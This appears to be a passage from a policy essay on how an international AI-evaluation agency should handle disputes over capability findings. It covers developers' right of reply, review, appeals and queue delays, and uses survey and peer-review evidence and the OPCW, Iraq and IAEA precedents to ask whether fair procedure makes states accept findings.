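A developer can't reply meaningfully unless someone on its side sees how the agency's staff tested the model. Using outside advisers reduces the risk that test questions will leak, but each dispute still exposes the questions to more people. If an agency has ten equivalent sets of tasks and retires one after every contested finding, it will run out of secret tests after ten disputes. The budget for replies should therefore include the cost of writing new tasks.

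Published reasons create a similar problem, because a developer that knows the threshold is 10 points can adjust a model until the measured gain is 9. The agency still has to publish the threshold, but it can vary the next task and keep it secret.

Review can delay an urgent pause, so the timetable puts the pause first. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a comparable rule for challenge inspections. The Executive Council considers the case throughout, but its deliberations may not delay the inspectors. An early pause gives the agency little reason to hurry, because it loses nothing while the developer waits. The pause therefore has an expiry date, which forces the staff to finish.

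Staff may also become careless if they expect reviewers to catch their mistakes. Suppose this doubles their false alarms, from 15% of harmless models to 30%. They would flag 270 of the 900 harmless models, and an independent second team would confirm about 40 of them. The chance that a confirmed model is dangerous would fall from 80% to 67%. The agency could discourage carelessness by publishing how often reviewers reject each team's findings.

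With more checks, sound findings are also more likely to be overturned. Suppose the reviewers, the expert committee, the council and the tribunal each have a 10% chance of wrongly overturning a correct finding. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that the finding survives all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. This is a reason to let most of these bodies return a finding for correction but not cancel it.

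The council is the body most likely to undo the scientists' work, since it can reject in an afternoon what reviewers took 18 days to establish, so it should send factual questions to reviewers instead of voting on them. The two appeals could also contradict each other if the state goes to the council and its developer goes to the tribunal. The council should decide first, within a fixed time, and the tribunal should then hear all the legal complaints together, including any about the council.

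### Too many appeals

An agency would have few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. If each contested finding occupied six of them for 25 days, six findings at once would occupy the whole unit and leave nobody to test other models.

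Delays grow suddenly as an office approaches its limit. Suppose an appeals office deals with one case at a time and can decide ten a month on average. If appeals arrive at random and vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from filing to decision as

1 / (10 − a) months,

where a is the number of appeals that arrive each month. With eight appeals a month, the average is half a month. With 9.5, it is two months. Developers who wanted to defeat the deadlines would need only a few extra appeals.

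The best way to screen appeals is to ask whether the alleged error could change the result. One official could decide this within three days. In the invented Model X case, the scoring correction would not justify an appeal alone, because it lowers the probability only from 58% to 55%, but the checklist would, because it could bring the probability below 50%. The official should consider all the alleged errors together, because several small ones may reverse a finding that none could reverse alone. Each party should also have to raise all its complaints in one appeal.

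Fees would also reduce the number of appeals, but they would discourage a small developer with a good case more than a large one with a bad case. Charging a party afterwards if its appeal was abusive is fairer. Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless the council agrees to change the number. A similar cap on appeals would be simpler than either kind of charge, but arbitrary. The United States and China would be the most likely to reach it, because they have most of the leading developers, and a country that had used its 20 appeals couldn't challenge the next finding even if it was wrong.

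When there is still a queue, the office should first hear cases where a pause is in force, because those developers are losing money every day. It should also reserve some time for challenges to clearances, since these may concern dangerous models that people are already using. It should move a case to the front of the queue if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

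## Whether these checks make states accept findings

The 30-day procedure for Model X takes time and money. Catching errors may justify both, but supporters of such checks also expect a government that has had a fair hearing to be more willing to accept a finding it dislikes.

A government can accept a finding by believing it, by obeying it, or by voting to enforce it against someone else, and it may do one without the others. Japan obeyed the International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling against its whaling programme, but its policy on whaling hardly changed. It promised to abide by the judgment and cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, then sent its ships back in late 2015 under a new programme. In 2019 it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

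The idea that fair treatment makes people accept decisions comes from psychology. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged disputes and found that people preferred procedures that let them present their own case. Tom Tyler later interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago about the police and courts. Their respect for the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. In more recent experiments, however, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found that procedure has some effect on whether people accept a political decision, but that liking the outcome has a much larger one.

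### What citizens value

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested the idea on international bodies by surveying about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some read a one-sentence description of an organization, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read no description. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. The survey covered the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

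| What the sentence described | Average rise in confidence | Nearest equivalent in an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 | None |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 | Short deadlines |
| Open decision-making | 0.425 | Published reasons |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 | Shared access to useful AI |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 | Catching dangerous models |
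| An equal say for members | 0.256 | Voting rules in the council |

All six effects are statistically significant, and half a point is about the difference between confidence in the UN's security work and confidence in the IMF. A sentence about openness raised confidence more than one about an equal say, which mildly supports publishing reasons. But a sentence about efficiency raised it at least as much as the one about openness, so if added checks made an agency slow, it might lose as much public confidence as it gained.

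For security alone, only openness and the effects on democracy made a significant difference. Each field had fewer answers to compare, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. It also didn't test a right of reply, scientific review or appeal.

A survey respondent reads a single sentence with no rebuttal, whereas the citizens of an accused state will hear their government call the agency biased. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, tested such messages in an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries. Statements by governments and civil society groups moved opinion more than statements by the organizations themselves, and criticism moved it more than praise. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that criticism from abroad can also backfire, because people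 may take it as contempt for their group and respond with anger or denial. An agency's careful procedure is therefore least likely to win over the public of the accused state.

Governments listen to officials, experts and business leaders more than to the average citizen. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) surveyed 860 such people and found that those satisfied with an organization's procedures and performance tended to regard it as legitimate. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, the link may arise partly because people who already like an organization judge its procedures more favorably.

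### What international officials expect

*How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, a draft paper by Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), reports an experiment on expected compliance instead of confidence. The participants were 978 officials from 35 organizations, including the IAEA. Each official read a description of an imaginary organization and judged how far its members would comply with its rules. The description varied at random in four ways. Answers ran from −2 (not comply) to 2 (fully comply), with "don't know" in the middle.

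| Change in the description | Effect on expected compliance | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions instead of public criticism | 0.170 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| All members can take part in decisions, instead of a few powerful states dominating | 0.145 | 0.01 to 0.28 |
| Inspections as well as states' own reports | 0.076 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Outside experts as well as staff | 0.060 | −0.06 to 0.18 |

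The experiment can't show whether fair decision-making matters more than independent scientific review, because the intervals overlap so much, although the results look better for fair decision-making. The effect of fair decision-making is about an eighth of the typical spread in the answers, and it becomes weaker when Tokhi and colleagues leave out the officials who answered "don't know". Only 8.4% of the people they invited took part, and the participants may believe in procedure more than most, since many of their jobs involve administering it.

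These officials were also predicting what governments in general would do. Those who worked on security were the most pessimistic, and 45% expected states to comply barely or not at all.

### Reviews of states by other states

In a peer review, states assess each other in turn and recommend changes, usually without any power to punish. Officials who have taken part in one can describe how governments behaved. *The authority of peer reviews among states* (Jongen, 2018) compared three peer reviews of anti-corruption measures, using answers from 272 of the 558 officials sampled and 45 interviews. The scores below run from 1 to 4, and higher is better.

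| | OECD | Council of Europe | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Pressure from other states | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Accuracy about each state | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Who approves the report | All members except the reviewed state | All members except the reviewed state | The reviewers and the reviewed state together |

Officials considered the review run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the most biased of the three, yet they also thought it put the most pressure on states. Interviewees cited the strong influence of the United States, which may explain both scores. Three reviews are too few to prove anything about bias in general, but the OECD's scores show that governments can feel pressure from a process they think unfair. Carraro's *A double-edged sword* similarly found that the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human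 rights succeeded in pressing states to comply, although participants often thought it unfair to certain groups of states.

The UN's corruption review gives the reviewed state a veto over its own report. Several African and Asian delegates told Jongen that the veto made governments more willing to listen and to carry out the recommendations. Others, mostly from Western Europe, suspected that states were toning down their reports, and this suspicion alone lowered their trust. The reviewed state can also keep the full report secret. Just over half of states allow publication (Carraro and Jongen 2020, *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*).

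A concession that persuades the accused state to accept a finding can make other governments less willing to accept it. A right of reply avoids most of this trade-off if the staff keep control of the text and attach the state's objections, but a veto over the text does not.

Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, compared the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make the recommendations, with UN committees of independent experts. Her survey and 40 interviews covered people who had taken part in one or the other. They considered the experts more accurate and the governments better at applying pressure. One interviewee said that recommendations from the governments' review are harder to reject than an expert's because "it is a country behind that recommendation". This supports having scientists establish what Model X can do and governments then hold a recorded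 vote on the consequences.

Carraro and Jongen (2018), in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, found that transparency in two UN reviews increased the pressure on states but made it harder for officials to learn from each other, and did not ensure equal treatment.

All this evidence concerns what participants believed, and their governments may have acted differently. The stakes were also lower than in a security case. A government that accepts a recommendation on bribery can spend years carrying it out, while one that accepts a finding against its best AI model may lose a military or commercial lead within days. In peer reviews, every state is reviewed in turn, which gives each a reason to judge the others fairly. Capability findings would fall mostly on the United States and China, so the other members would have less reason to be fair to them.

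### One team and two Syrian governments

Syria's old government refused the OPCW's investigators access until it fell in December 2024, and the new authorities then let them in and handed over documents. The government changed during a single investigation, which ran from March 2024 to December 2025, and the OPCW team used the same methods as in its earlier cases.

Syria's cooperation changed completely while the procedure stayed the same, so the procedure can't explain the change. Political interest is the obvious explanation. The old government was the suspect. The new one came from the opposition, lost nothing from a finding against the old government's air force, and wanted foreign governments to lift sanctions and restore Syria's rights in the OPCW.

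However, the case does not show that procedure is useless. Measuring its effect would require varying procedure while political interests stayed the same, but in Syria the interests changed while the procedure stayed the same. It is hard to see how a careless team could have had less success with the old government, but it might have been less useful to the new one, since a discredited team's finding would have done little damage to the old government's reputation. A harder test will come if investigators ever ask the new authorities for evidence against their own forces.

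### Iraq in 2003

In Iraq's case, it was the accusing state that would not accept the inspectors' findings. The UN Security Council voted unanimously in November 2002 to send inspectors back. A UN commission led by Hans Blix carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA looked for a nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived one. Blix had found no stockpiles, but he reported that Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons and asked for several more months.

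The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Their own search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

ElBaradei was right and Blix's caution was reasonable, but neither could prevent the war. The nuclear case shows more clearly that a state can disregard a finding, because Blix had not cleared Iraq of having other banned weapons, and an honest reader of his reports could have remained suspicious. The American government had the nuclear finding, including proof that the documents about uranium from Niger were fake, and invaded anyway.

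The undecided governments behaved differently. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a further resolution to clear the way for force and needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes. They lobbied Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan for weeks but failed to win enough support, and on 17 March they abandoned the resolution without a vote. The inspectors' reports gave those six countries a respectable reason to hold out against the United States. They also had other reasons, including hostile public opinion at home and the knowledge that France would probably veto the resolution anyway, so nobody can say how much the inspections contributed.

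### The argument over the IAEA's credibility

After the IAEA Board's June 2025 finding and the Israeli and American air strikes that followed, Iran accused the Director General of "partiality and passivity" and in July suspended cooperation with the agency by law. Alvira (2026) argues in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that this was the wrong response because Iran blamed the agency's technical staff for a political decision by the Board. In her view, a state in this position should resolve the open questions instead of discrediting the inspectors.

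The distinction between staff and Board is sound, but it applies to only some of Iran's complaints. Iran had also objected to the staff's own report, which it had not been able to correct in draft.

Alvira also notes that neither the Board nor the agency's general conference has ever agreed on a definition of "non-compliance". This leaves the Board free to treat unusual cases differently, but people can mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a secret weapons programme. She cites reports that Israel timed its attack to follow the resolution and used the resolution to justify war.

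An accused state has little reason to cooperate with inspectors, even fair ones, if their findings may help an enemy justify bombing it. This problem would be acute under the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, because it expressly provides for sabotage and air strikes. An agency can reduce the risk of misreading by stating what a finding does not establish. The Model X finding, for example, states that it does not determine whether any state has broken the treaty. But an agency can't control what governments do with a finding afterwards.

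Iran's accusations seem to have done the agency little harm beyond the loss of Iran's own cooperation. The Board's support for action against Iran was slightly higher in September 2026 than in June 2025, although some of the Board's members had changed in between.

### Developers

None of the experiments described here asked companies about a finding against their own product. The nearest example is the American order of June 2026, which Anthropic obeyed although the government had not explained its concerns. The order had the force of law, and companies usually obey such orders whether or not they think the procedure is fair.

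Fair treatment probably matters more for the help that an agency can't compel. The developer's engineers know best how to get a strong performance out of Model X, but a developer that expects the agency's staff to ignore its reply has little reason to share what they know, and is more likely to go to court. This is a guess based on incentives. A developer with a dangerous model would have reason to withhold help even from a perfectly fair agency.

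### Why procedure might matter, and why it might not

The argument for these checks depends on their effect on undecided states. A small government with no AI laboratory can't repeat the Model X trial, but it can see whether the developer had a chance to answer and whether independent scientists checked the result. Tokhi and colleagues describe research in which people use fairness as a shortcut for judging whether a decision-maker is trustworthy.

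Even a small effect on such governments can change a vote. In the invented Model X case, 15 of the council's 35 members wanted to keep the finding, 9 wanted to reject it and 11 would have abstained. Suppose that a finding needs 18 votes, and that each of the 11 has a 20% chance of deciding to support it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three do so is 38%. One of the analyses by Tokhi and colleagues implies that open decision-making raised the odds of a more optimistic answer by about 30%. If a fair procedure raised each government's odds of support by the same amount, its chance would go from 20% to

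(0.25 × 1.3) / (1 + 0.25 × 1.3) ≈ 24.5%,

and the chance of getting three more votes would rise to 53%. An accused state with a 1% chance of accepting the finding would go only to 1.3%. The calculation borrows an estimate about officials' opinions and applies it to governments' votes, and the gain would be smaller if the 11 voted as a bloc. But it shows how procedure could decide a case without having any visible effect on the accused.

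Fair procedure also takes away excuses for rejecting a finding. If the OPCW had published the dissenting assessment in the Douma dispute, Russia and Syria could not have complained that it was suppressed, and governments that wanted to stay neutral would have found it harder to justify neutrality.

Sceptics can reply that a government with a strong interest in rejecting a finding will always find another excuse to do so. They can point to the old Syrian government, which ignored every invitation to reply, and to the American government in 2003. They can also argue that states judge a procedure by its results, praising inspectors in one case and attacking the same inspectors in the next. On this view, undecided states also act on their interests. They abstain because they trade with both sides, and a better-reasoned finding does not change that.

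The sceptics are probably right that these checks do not make an accused state accept a finding when it has a great deal to lose. The evidence on undecided states is thin, but it slightly favours the view that the checks help, and the sceptics' best examples concern governments that had already made up their minds.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could run an experiment with diplomats in which they varied both the procedure and the outcome. Some would read that an agency had found an ally's model dangerous after a full hearing, others that it had done so without one, and others would read the same two accounts about a rival. If only outcomes matter, the hearing should make no difference once the researchers compare like with like. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support, they would need about

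2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 392

diplomats in each of two groups. That is a lot of diplomats, though each could judge several cases, which would reduce the number.

Evidence from real votes would be more convincing, but a council of 35 states might consider only a few findings a year, and the agency could hardly deny some accused states a hearing for the sake of research. It could, however, randomly assign optional extras, such as a technical briefing by the outside reviewers for half of the undecided governments before each vote, and see over several years whether the governments offered one abstained less often than the rest.

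The agency could also ask every council member to record any objections to the test procedure before the staff open the results. If governments approve a procedure and then denounce it only when their own side loses, that would support the sceptics. If a government approves the procedure and then votes against its own ally, that would be much better evidence for the effect of fair procedure than any survey.
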